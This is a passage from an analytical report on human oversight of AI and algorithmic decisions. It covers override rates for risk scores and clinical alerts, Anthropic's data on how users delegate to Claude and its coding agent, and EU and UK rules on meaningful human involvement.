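The safety analysis also indicates what a hospital could lose by letting the software clear more examinations alone. Radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7 and found six cancers. At 50 examinations an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer. Under the routing rule, the software should clear these examinations alone only if the radiologists' time would prevent more harm elsewhere. The trial did not test whether it would, and Lång and colleagues point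 to unresolved legal and ethical questions about using AI as the only reader.

They also warn that radiologists could rely too much on the AI once studies show it is safe. If the only radiologist reading a low-risk mammogram stops looking carefully, the software in effect clears the woman by itself, although the hospital delegated only the choice of how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

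## Routine acceptance and override in deployed systems

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist could call a woman back for tests even if the software rated her mammogram as low-risk. Most deployed systems similarly let people override the AI's recommendation. Some people almost never do and others do nearly every time, but how often they override the AI doesn't show whether their decisions are good.

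### What counts as an override

A person overrides a system when they notice its recommendation and make a final decision that goes against it. If the wrist software returns "fracture, 85%" and the clinician reads this but sends the patient home, she has overridden the software. If she never looked at its answer, she ignored it. If she marks an old break and the software lowers its answer to 30%, she has corrected an input, and sending the patient home now agrees with the software. If she passes the scan to a senior colleague, she has escalated the case without yet making a decision.

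Records often don't show these differences clearly. When the Dutch police dropped a violence-prediction score in 2023, it was unclear whether officers were still using it, according to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023). An override rate is hard to interpret if people may not have read the advice.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared (60%). In 650 of those overrides, their stated reason was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If those reasons are taken at face value, the clinicians had not rejected the advice and only wanted to check something first. However, some may have clicked whichever reason closed the alert fastest.

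### When a right to override becomes delegation

A clinician who never overrides the software has in effect delegated the cases to it, even though she signs every report and nobody decided that she should delegate them. Occasional overrides have little effect on accuracy, since overriding 5 of 1,000 answers can change it by at most half a percentage point.

A low override rate can be reasonable. If the software misreads only 5 of 1,000 scans and a reviewer overrides only those five, she has made the right decision on every scan.

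### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose an AI system is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Two reviewers check its answers, and each overrides 50.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's right answers before review | 900 | 900 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| AI errors caught | 20 | 40 |
| Right answers spoiled | 30 | 10 |
| Right answers after review | 890 (89%) | 930 (93%) |

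Both have an override rate of 5%, but A makes the results worse and B makes them better. Let n be the number of overrides and p the share of them in which the reviewer is right. On a yes-or-no question, one party must be right whenever the two disagree, so each override either gains a right answer or loses one:

change in right answers = np − n(1 − p) = n(2p − 1)

Overriding helps only if p, the share of disagreements in which the person is right, is greater than one half. Reviewer A is right in 40% of them, for a net loss of 10 correct answers, and Reviewer B is right in 80%, for a net gain of 30.

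Reviewer A is four times as good at finding errors as someone overriding answers at random, but still lowers the accuracy because the AI makes so few errors. Overriding 50 answers at random would catch about 5 errors and spoil 45 right answers, bringing accuracy to 86%.

The rule changes if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose missing a fracture is four times as bad as an unnecessary cast. Overriding "no fracture" then helps if the clinician is right more than one time in five, whereas overriding "fracture" helps only if she is right more than four times in five. The rule also changes with more than two options, because she might replace one wrong answer with another.

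### Pretrial risk scores

Some of the best evidence on the accuracy of overrides comes from US courts, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A scoring system estimated the risk that each defendant would miss court or face a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason.

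Evaluating these overrides is difficult because a detained defendant has no chance to miss court. The city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the judges faced similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their records show roughly how such defendants behave when free. The researchers extrapolated from those records to estimate how much misconduct would follow if release depended on the score alone. They compared each judge with the estimate for that judge's release rate, so that judges didn't look better merely for detaining more people.

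On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the score, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding at random.

Like reviewers A and B, the more and less skilled judges overrode at similar rates, and they did so for defendants who looked similar on the measures that the score used. The difference in skill seems to come from how the judges used other information. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. *Man and machine*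 (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the evidence on how the better judges use such information as only suggestive, because the sample of 62 judges is small.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a different picture. The Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, fed into a recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit. The researchers randomly selected the hearings at which the judge saw the recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from this trial. The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in an earlier version allow a comparison with the mid-Atlantic city:

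| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855 | 948 |
| All recommendations overridden | 18% | 24% |
| Lenient recommendations overridden | 12% | 11% |
| Harsh recommendations overridden | 54% | 48% |

In both places, judges rejected about half of the harsh recommendations but about one in nine of the lenient ones. The overall rejection rate doesn't show this difference, and a harsher score would change that rate even if the judges behaved as before.

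In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of the cases where it was hidden, so showing it increased agreement only slightly. It did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The score alone did worse than the judge, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a new crime. The data clearly favoured the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio the data were inconclusive, and they did not favour the score at any ratio.

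The two studies measure somewhat different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, which tests whether the judge or the score is better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. In the Dane County comparison, the score also does worse because it recommends cash bail too often, which the court could reduce by moving the cut-off. The Dane County results also come from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases. They cover a single judge, as the Harvard Gazette reported in its article of the same title (2024), and that judge could belong to the skilled minority.

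### Medication alerts in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn about the dose, an allergy or a dangerous combination. The doctor can override the alert by prescribing the drug anyway. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports results from a specialist hospital that used three levels of alert.

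| Level of alert | Alerts | Share that stopped the prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Across all three levels, 67% of alerts did not stop the prescription, but no single level had a rate close to that. The hospital could lower the overall figure by deleting the reminders, even if every doctor prescribed as before. The levels also covered different kinds of problem, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the strength of an alert alone changes behaviour.

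Overriding was even more common in an older study by Phansalkar and colleagues, cited in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025). Clinicians in that study overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%.

None of these figures shows how many overrides were right. The same review describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were later judged clinically insignificant, leaving about four important ones. A doctor who dismissed all 48 would be right 92% of the time, which passes the test of one half, but would miss every important alert. Dismissing every alert would do less harm than obeying every alert only if missing an important one is less than 11.5 times as bad as obeying a needless one (92 ÷ 8). The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer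 alerts.

### Police risk scores in Spain

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to assess a woman's risk of further violence from a partner or former partner. Her risk level determines her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks to measures such as an alarm button. By January 2025, police had made more than 7.1 million assessments, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets the current protocol. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describe VioGén's formulas as classical statistics rather than AI, but officers still choose whether to accept or change its recommendation, as they would with an AI system.

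The best-known figure for Spain's VioGén system is that police officers keep the risk level it calculates in 95% of cases. Officials gave this figure to the New York Times for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which The Star republished, and it also appears in an external audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study, so the later reports may be repeating an old number.

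Eticas may be right that the decision is being left to an algorithm, but a 95% acceptance rate doesn't prove it, since reviewers A and B also accepted 95% of answers. Officers using VioGén also could raise the risk level but not lower it, according to Martinez and colleagues. An officer who thought a level was too high therefore had to keep it, and the statistics would count this as acceptance.

The accuracy of the officers' overrides is unknown. According to the New York Times report, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had one of these two ratings. The ratings missed some women in grave danger, but the figures don't show whether officers would have recognised it. If most women receive low ratings, many killings will follow low ratings even when each of those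 women faces a smaller risk than women rated higher.

An officer's decision to raise a level is even harder to judge. If the woman suffers no further violence, the extra protection may have worked, or she may not have needed it.

The new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025, along with a new version of the system. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model removes the lowest risk level. The 95% figure predates these changes, so it does not measure how officers use the system now.

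### Why responses become routine

Lack of time is one likely cause. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges generally decided beforehand, using a report that included the recommendation. The report may also anchor their judgement before they have considered the case.

Under pressure, people probably do whatever takes the least effort. That means keeping the risk level on the screen for a police officer, and clicking past the alert for a doctor halfway through a prescription. This would explain why people routinely accept risk scores but override alerts. In both settings, the person may add very little judgement.

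*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how clinicians who see many false alarms come to override alerts automatically and then miss the ones that could prevent harm. Some false alarms are simple faults, such as an alert listed in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) that was meant for hospital admissions but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. According to the review that cites Phansalkar, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a visit produced more of them.

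Fear of blame can push people to follow a recommendation. A judge who releases someone against advice has more to explain if that person commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Fear of blame can't fully explain how judges respond to such advice, though, since they normally reject about half of it.

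The form of the advice also affects decisions. Kentucky judges already had risk predictions when the state added recommendations in 2011. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that the recommendations changed bail decisions even where the predictions stayed the same. A judge can treat a risk score as one fact among several, but must follow or reject a recommendation.

People also override a system because they have information it doesn't use. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examines warnings about certain painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down those drugs slowly. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, but 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. A clinician may reasonably think that a patient who tolerated the drug last time will tolerate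 it again. The counts can't show whether that reasoning was correct, but they suggest the overrides were not merely a reflex.

### The case for discretion

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives several reasons for letting people override an algorithm's score. The data may contain an error, or a case may have an unusual feature that makes the score unreliable. People may also prefer a human decision because they consider individual judgement morally better or more legitimate. Better predictions would weaken the first two reasons but not the last.

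A person may also have goals beyond what the score measures. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which is what the score measured. At sentencing, judges can pursue several goals. A judge who gives a shorter sentence to a parent of young children may agree with a prediction that the parent will reoffend. Counting this override as a mistake would treat a difference in values as a prediction error.

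Discretion doesn't guarantee individual attention, however. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* cites a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton that accurately modeled British bail decisions with simple decision trees that used only a few facts. People may also use discretion for bad ends. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and that racial disparities in release grew.

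It is also hard to measure how well people use discretion, because the evidence needed to judge some overrides is often missing. Suppose judges release 100 defendants against a system's advice and detain another 100 against its advice. If 30 of those released commit misconduct, the other 70 releases were right. But nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released, so a court that counted only known outcomes could evaluate only its lenient overrides.

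Researchers can partly fill this gap by comparing judges who received similar cases, as Angelova and colleagues did. This method is more reliable for judges as a group than for any one judge, and they warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to establish how an individual judge performs. A court that wanted to let only the most skilled tenth of its judges override the score could not reliably identify those judges from these data.

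## Patterns in everyday use of chatbots and agents

Judges, doctors and police officers mostly have to use the interaction pattern their system's designers chose, but a chatbot user can choose a new one with every message. Suppose the clinician has a general chatbot open beside her patient's scan. If she asks whether the wrist is broken, she gets request-driven assistance. If she gives her own reading first and asks for comments, she gets something close to AI-follow assistance. Telling the chatbot to question her before it answers makes the exchange an AI-guided dialogue, and pointing out an old break it missed is user-guided adjustment. If she asks for a discharge letter and sends it unread, she has delegated the letter.

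The interface looks the same in all these cases, so researchers have to classify the conversations to identify the pattern. Few people outside the companies that run chatbots can see enough conversations to do this, so much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude.

### Five patterns in conversations with Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. The March 2026 edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), lists five patterns in two groups, automation and augmentation. The table adds invented examples.

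| Pattern | What the person does | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with little back-and-forth | "Translate this advice on caring for a cast" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then sends feedback on the result | "Now make it shorter" | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on something with Claude over several turns | Drafting a rule for when to repeat an X-ray | Augmentation |
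| Learning | Asks for an explanation | "Why do some fractures not show at first?" | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for comments on their own work | "Here is my reading. Have I missed anything?" | Augmentation |

In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) defines a conversation as automated when the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. "Augmentation" again describes how people use the AI and does not measure how well they do with it.

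The Index's home page describes augmentation as collaborating with Claude and automation as delegating to it, but these groups don't match the test of mutual adjustment. In the June edition's example of a feedback loop, a person asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. This exchange counts as automation, yet it passes the test because the first draft prompted the second request, which changed the draft. Learning counts as augmentation even if someone asks one question, reads the explanation and leaves.

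The January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives*, by Anthropic (2026), follows the shares on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, through 2025:

| | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Directive pattern alone | 27% | 39% | 32% |

By February 2026, augmentation had reached 53%, according to PPC Land, partly reversing the rise in delegation up to August. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory that persists between conversations, may have encouraged more back-and-forth. The company still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation, because the automation share remained above its level at the start of 2025. Four readings in 13 months are too few to establish whether that is right.

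Experienced users delegate less in chat. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier used the directive pattern in 29.4% of conversations, compared with 38.1% for newer users, according to Built In's *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job*. They also iterated on tasks slightly more often (28.2% versus 24.5%). Anthropic had earlier suggested that experienced users might automate more. In its data, experienced users' conversations also succeeded more often, by about four percentage points after adjusting for task, model, country and type of use, although Claude judged success. People may learn with practice that iterating works better. Those who got little out of Claude may also have stopped using it, which would leave a group that had worked this way from the start.

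### Who leads in 250,000 conversations

Shao and colleagues analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. They used the Human Agency Scale, which runs from the AI acting alone (H1) to complete human control (H5). In 72% of conversations the person led and the AI assisted (H4), and in 18.2% the AI did the task with little or no human input (H1 and H2). Equal partnership (H3) and complete human control (H5) together made up at most about 10%.

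The AI most often took over when the output was easy to specify and mistakes were easy to fix. H1 and H2 made up 58.7% of conversations about making presentation slides, 53.3% about converting document formats and 42.9% about creating spreadsheets, but only 4.9% about personal medical guidance and 4.2% about fixing consumer hardware. However, conversations about nearly every kind of task spanned the whole scale, so the task alone didn't determine how much control people kept.

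The study also rated each task by how reversible its outcome was, who would see it and how much harm an error could cause. About a third of conversations had no task to rate. Of the rest, 20% had trivial stakes, 24% were operational (moderate stakes, usually within a team), 44% were consequential and 12% were high-stakes, such as a legal filing.

People were more active when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and people used the output unchanged in 21% of trivial conversations but 13% of high-stakes ones. They mainly reworked the output in 46% of conversations about trivial tasks, 49% about operational tasks and 60% about consequential ones.

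For high-stakes tasks, though, reworking fell back to 52%. Critique, which had peaked at 18% for operational tasks, also declined. The share of conversations in which people mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% for consequential tasks to 21% for high-stakes ones. Shao and colleagues call this reversal closer scrutiny in their results, but warn in their conclusion that it might weaken human oversight where it matters most. Either could be true, since someone who asks what a contract clause means may be looking for a mistake or may be about to sign a contract they don't know how to change.

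People asked for the entire output at once in 41% of conversations. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that people usually think of using AI as delegating, but their paper also describes most conversations as human-led.

### Whether "human-led" means collaborative

The definition of "human-led" explains part of the tension. The model that labelled the conversations had to choose that label (H4) if the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". A person who asks about a sore wrist has to describe the symptoms, so the conversation fits H4 even if they then follow the advice without question. This may be one reason medical guidance seems so strongly human-led. Equal partnership had a much stricter definition, which required the pair to outperform either party alone. No transcript can show that, so the label's rarity is weak evidence of how often people and Claude worked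 as partners.

Mutual adjustment requires influence in both directions. Suppose the patient describes his wrist, the chatbot suggests a sprain, and he stays at home. The chatbot's suggestion depended on his description, but he never responded to it. If he replies that the pain is at the base of his thumb, and the chatbot then advises an X-ray, each has changed the other's contribution. Both conversations could be classified as H4, but only the second meets the test for mutual adjustment.

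The paper's data on "friction" show more clearly how often this happens. Friction means anything that slows the user's progress, such as a vague request or a wrong answer, and it occurred in about half of all conversations. In about half of those, or roughly a quarter of all conversations, the user repaired the problem directly, for example by correcting the output or supplying missing information. Of the conversations with repairs, 61.8% ended productively, which is about 15% of all conversations.

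This is a rough measure of mutual adjustment because it misses people who redirected the AI when nothing had gone wrong, and it may include repairs that the AI ignored. Still, dialogue and user-guided adjustment made up at most 11% of the sequences in the review of published experiments, and that figure reflects what interfaces allowed rather than what people did. Two-way exchange therefore seems more common in chat than in the experiments, but much less common than "human-led" conversations.

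In many of these exchanges, however, people wanted text, code or an explanation rather than help with a decision about a case. Even when someone faced a decision, the conversation may not include it. The patient with the sore wrist might decide whether to go to hospital after closing the chat, and a person who seems to have used an answer unchanged might edit it later.

The data also come from one developer's consumer chat service and exclude Claude's agent products. Anthropic ran the analysis on its own system and gave the researchers only grouped results, after removing fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies. Shao and colleagues say that they worked independently and that the conclusions are their own. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude's usage data, and their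 study was apparently one of these. Anthropic released the grouped data, so others can check the calculations, but they can't read the conversations to check the labels.

The researchers couldn't do so either. They tested the labelling instructions on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For each question, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with an AI model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until all ten matched. Agreement on examples used to write the instructions is weak evidence about new conversations. Even ten matches on ten new examples would be consistent with an error rate of about one in four. With errors on that scale, H4 would probably still be the largest group, but the 10% left for partnership and full human control could be far too high or too low.

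### Approving and interrupting agents

A chatbot's answer usually has no effect until someone uses it. An agent can take many actions after one request, such as editing files or running programs. People working with an agent therefore have to decide when to check its actions as well as whether to accept the result.

The same person may delegate more or less depending on the product they use. According to Anthropic, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges in chat and Cowork, an agent for office work. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much the AI decided for itself, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher. About two thirds of this gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work. A gap remained when the company compared sessions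 that used the same model, so the product seems to matter more than the model.

Claude Code's default settings once required the user to approve each action. Users could switch to automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic studied both in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. Blockchain News reports these rates from the study:

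| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

If each turn had the same independent chance of interruption, these rates would produce at least one interruption in about 40% of ten-turn sessions for new users and 61% for experienced ones. Experienced users seem to move from checking every step in advance (being "in the loop") to watching for problems (being "on the loop"). Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* explains that they step in when something seems unusual.

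The rates don't show that this kind of supervision works better. People may interrupt to correct a mistake, but also because they forgot a detail or changed their minds. The comparison is also between different people. The data on automatic approval cover only those who signed up after 19 September 2025 (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by MarketNews, 2026). Automatic approval exceeded 40% at 750 sessions. To reach that number before the study came out, someone would have needed about five sessions a day, and such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Anthropic also cautions that part of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026).

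The longest unsupervised runs also got longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to jc-aiwiki, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Agents can also return control to the user themselves. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it, according to ai-agent-economy in *Claude Code Auto Mode*, although this may not hold for every kind of task. When the answer changes what the agent does next, the exchange resembles AI-guided dialogue.

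Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company suggests that manual review can become a habit, but as with officers who accept a risk score, the approval rate alone isn't enough to prove this.

Anthropic has since changed the default on several plans to "auto mode", which doesn't wait for the user to approve each routine action. The company says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested, but it was assessing its own product. The earlier approval rates describe people who had to choose automation. Now that automation is the default on those plans, a rise in automatic approval would be weak evidence of greater trust.

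Reviewing everything an agent produces may also take too long. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, Anthropic's interactive agents were logging six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read all their agents' output. Yet the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The share of interactive sessions used to set up, direct or supervise AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic builds these agents and has reorganised its work around them, so other workplaces may look quite different.

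### Recording delegation as it happens

Approval and interruption rates each record one kind of action. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, propose recording the whole sequence in what they call a delegation trace. For each task, the trace has three parts:

trace = (scope, oversight, recovery)

Scope is how much of the task the person hands over and how central that part is to the result. Oversight is what the person does to check the AI's work, such as inspecting evidence or editing a draft. Recovery is whether they notice a problem, stop or reverse the AI's work, and take back control. Software would infer all three from people's ordinary actions, without interrupting them with questions. Researchers would also record time pressure, how competent the person thinks the AI is, and how risky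 they think the task is.

Suppose two clinicians use an agent that drafts reports on wrist scans and books follow-up appointments:

| | First clinician | Second clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 20 reports and their bookings | 5 reports, no bookings |
| Oversight | Opens the 10 least clear scans and edits 3 reports | Signs the reports without opening a scan |
| Recovery | Sees a booking at the wrong clinic, stops the agent and rebooks | None |

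The first clinician delegates four times as many reports, but she also supervises the agent more closely. Chiatti and colleagues argue that delegation and supervision should be considered together because broad delegation with timely recovery may be better oversight than narrow delegation without real inspection.

A trace can record that a clinician opened a scan, but not how carefully she looked at it. If she never takes back control, the agent may have made no mistakes, or she may have missed the ones it made. Inserting known errors would help distinguish these cases, and Chiatti and colleagues plan to do this in a future study. They have not yet built or tested the system.

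An experiment at a university in Milan measured only how people intended to use AI. Fifty-six people, most of them computer science students, each answered seven questions about short videos and then saw an AI's answer. They then said how they would use the AI for a similar task. They chose to use it and verify its output in 59% of cases, to reject its help in 29% and to delegate fully in 12%. Even when they gave the AI one of the top two ratings on a five-point trust scale, they chose to keep control 79% of the time. However, saying they would verify took no time, and people may check less when each check delays their work.

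Willingness to delegate also rose over the seven tasks, although trust showed no matching trend. The participants may have grown used to the AI or become tired. If the same happens with real agents, surveys of trust would not show the rise in delegation.

### What chat data cannot show about agents

Conversation data were designed for exchanges in which the chatbot answers and then waits for the next message. In a chat, 13 rounds suggest that the user is involved, while a single prompt suggests delegation. With an agent, the number of messages could be the same whether a single prompt starts a ten-second correction or an hour of work, and whether the user watches every step or leaves the room.

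Labels such as "used unchanged" and "reworked" also fit only output that the person sees before it takes effect. If an agent emails 20 patients with the wrong appointment time, the clinician can correct the template afterwards, but the patients already have the message. A study of oversight would need to record which actions were reversible and whether the clinician stepped in before or after the irreversible ones.

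Changes in chat use may also reflect which tasks people have stopped using chat for. Anthropic reports that coding has been moving from augmentative use on Claude.ai to more automated workflows elsewhere. Someone who moves a task this way delegates more than before, but chat data no longer include that task. Moving tasks to agents can even raise the share of augmentation in chat. If 53 of 100 conversations are augmentation and people move ten of the directive ones to an agent, the share rises to 53 out of 90, or 59%, although nobody has started to work more closely with the AI.

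## Designing oversight to fit the pattern

A hospital that buys fracture software must also decide what the people overseeing it should do. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act partly answers this for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires the company that provides such a system to enable overseers to do five things. The article doesn't mention interaction patterns, but each of the five is much easier to do in some patterns than in others.

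| What the overseer must be able to do | Patterns that make it usable | Where it is hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions | AI-follow assistance, because the clinician can compare her readings with the AI's | Delegation, if she sees only the scans the software sends her |
| Remain aware of automation bias | AI-follow assistance, because it records when she gives up a right reading for a wrong answer | AI-first assistance, because there is no earlier reading to compare |
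| Interpret the output correctly | User-guided adjustment, because she can see how a correction changes the answer | Secondary assistance, if she doesn't know what a bone density estimate implies |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Any pattern in which she decides after seeing the output | Delegation, if the report goes out before anyone reads it |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Delegation with a delay and a view of the work in progress | Delegation without them, because she learns of mistakes too late |

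People don't always use a stop button well. In the quiz tournament, teams usually muted an AI teammate too late, even though they saw its mistakes. A clinician who sees only the scans the software passes to her may have no reason to press one.

Article 14 prescribes a specific procedure only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

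None of these requirements applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The later date would probably apply to fracture software sold as a medical device.

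The organisation that uses the system has separate duties under Article 26 of the EU AI Act. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act still focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but the hospital decides how much time a clinician has for each scan.

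### Tests of meaningful human involvement

Data protection law also regulates decisions in which no person really took part. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with three exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation document, interprets "solely" as "without meaningful human intervention". In its final guidance, the Dutch regulator asks human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

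In August 2026, the same regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case. Uber's process suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). The regulator found that no human assessment took place, according to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*. Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

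UK law has diverged from the EU's. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes how it moved on 5 February 2026 from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK's data protection regulator explains the phrase in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

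- review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO wants organisations to apply these criteria to every decision about a person and to keep a record of how the human was involved. It is also preparing a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

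The criteria for meaningful involvement don't favour the patterns with the most exchange between the person and the AI. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. This resembles AI-first assistance and counts as meaningful involvement, but it wouldn't count if the manager issued a warning for every flag without reading the data.

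A decision made through AI-guided dialogue could legally count as solely automated, despite the many turns. The ICO says a decision is still automated if a person only enters data and the system decides. Suppose a benefits officer asks an applicant the questions a chatbot supplies, types in the replies and issues whatever decision the chatbot returns. The exchange meets the test of mutual adjustment, but no person weighed the claim, so the decision would probably be solely automated in law.

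For the intelligence services, the 2025 Act has a much weaker test than meaningful involvement, which depends on the interaction pattern people actually use. The services' decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A "reject" button that nobody ever presses would be enough to avoid that label.

### Green's argument against oversight policies

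Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Policies let governments use algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People can't reliably do what these policies expect, because they follow wrong recommendations and override right ones.
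3. The condition therefore gives little protection against a flawed algorithm.
4. The overseer's presence still makes the algorithm seem safe to adopt, and shifts blame for its errors away from the agency that chose it and the company that built it.

If all four claims are right, an oversight policy can legitimise a system that an agency should never have used. Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and submit this evidence to public review.

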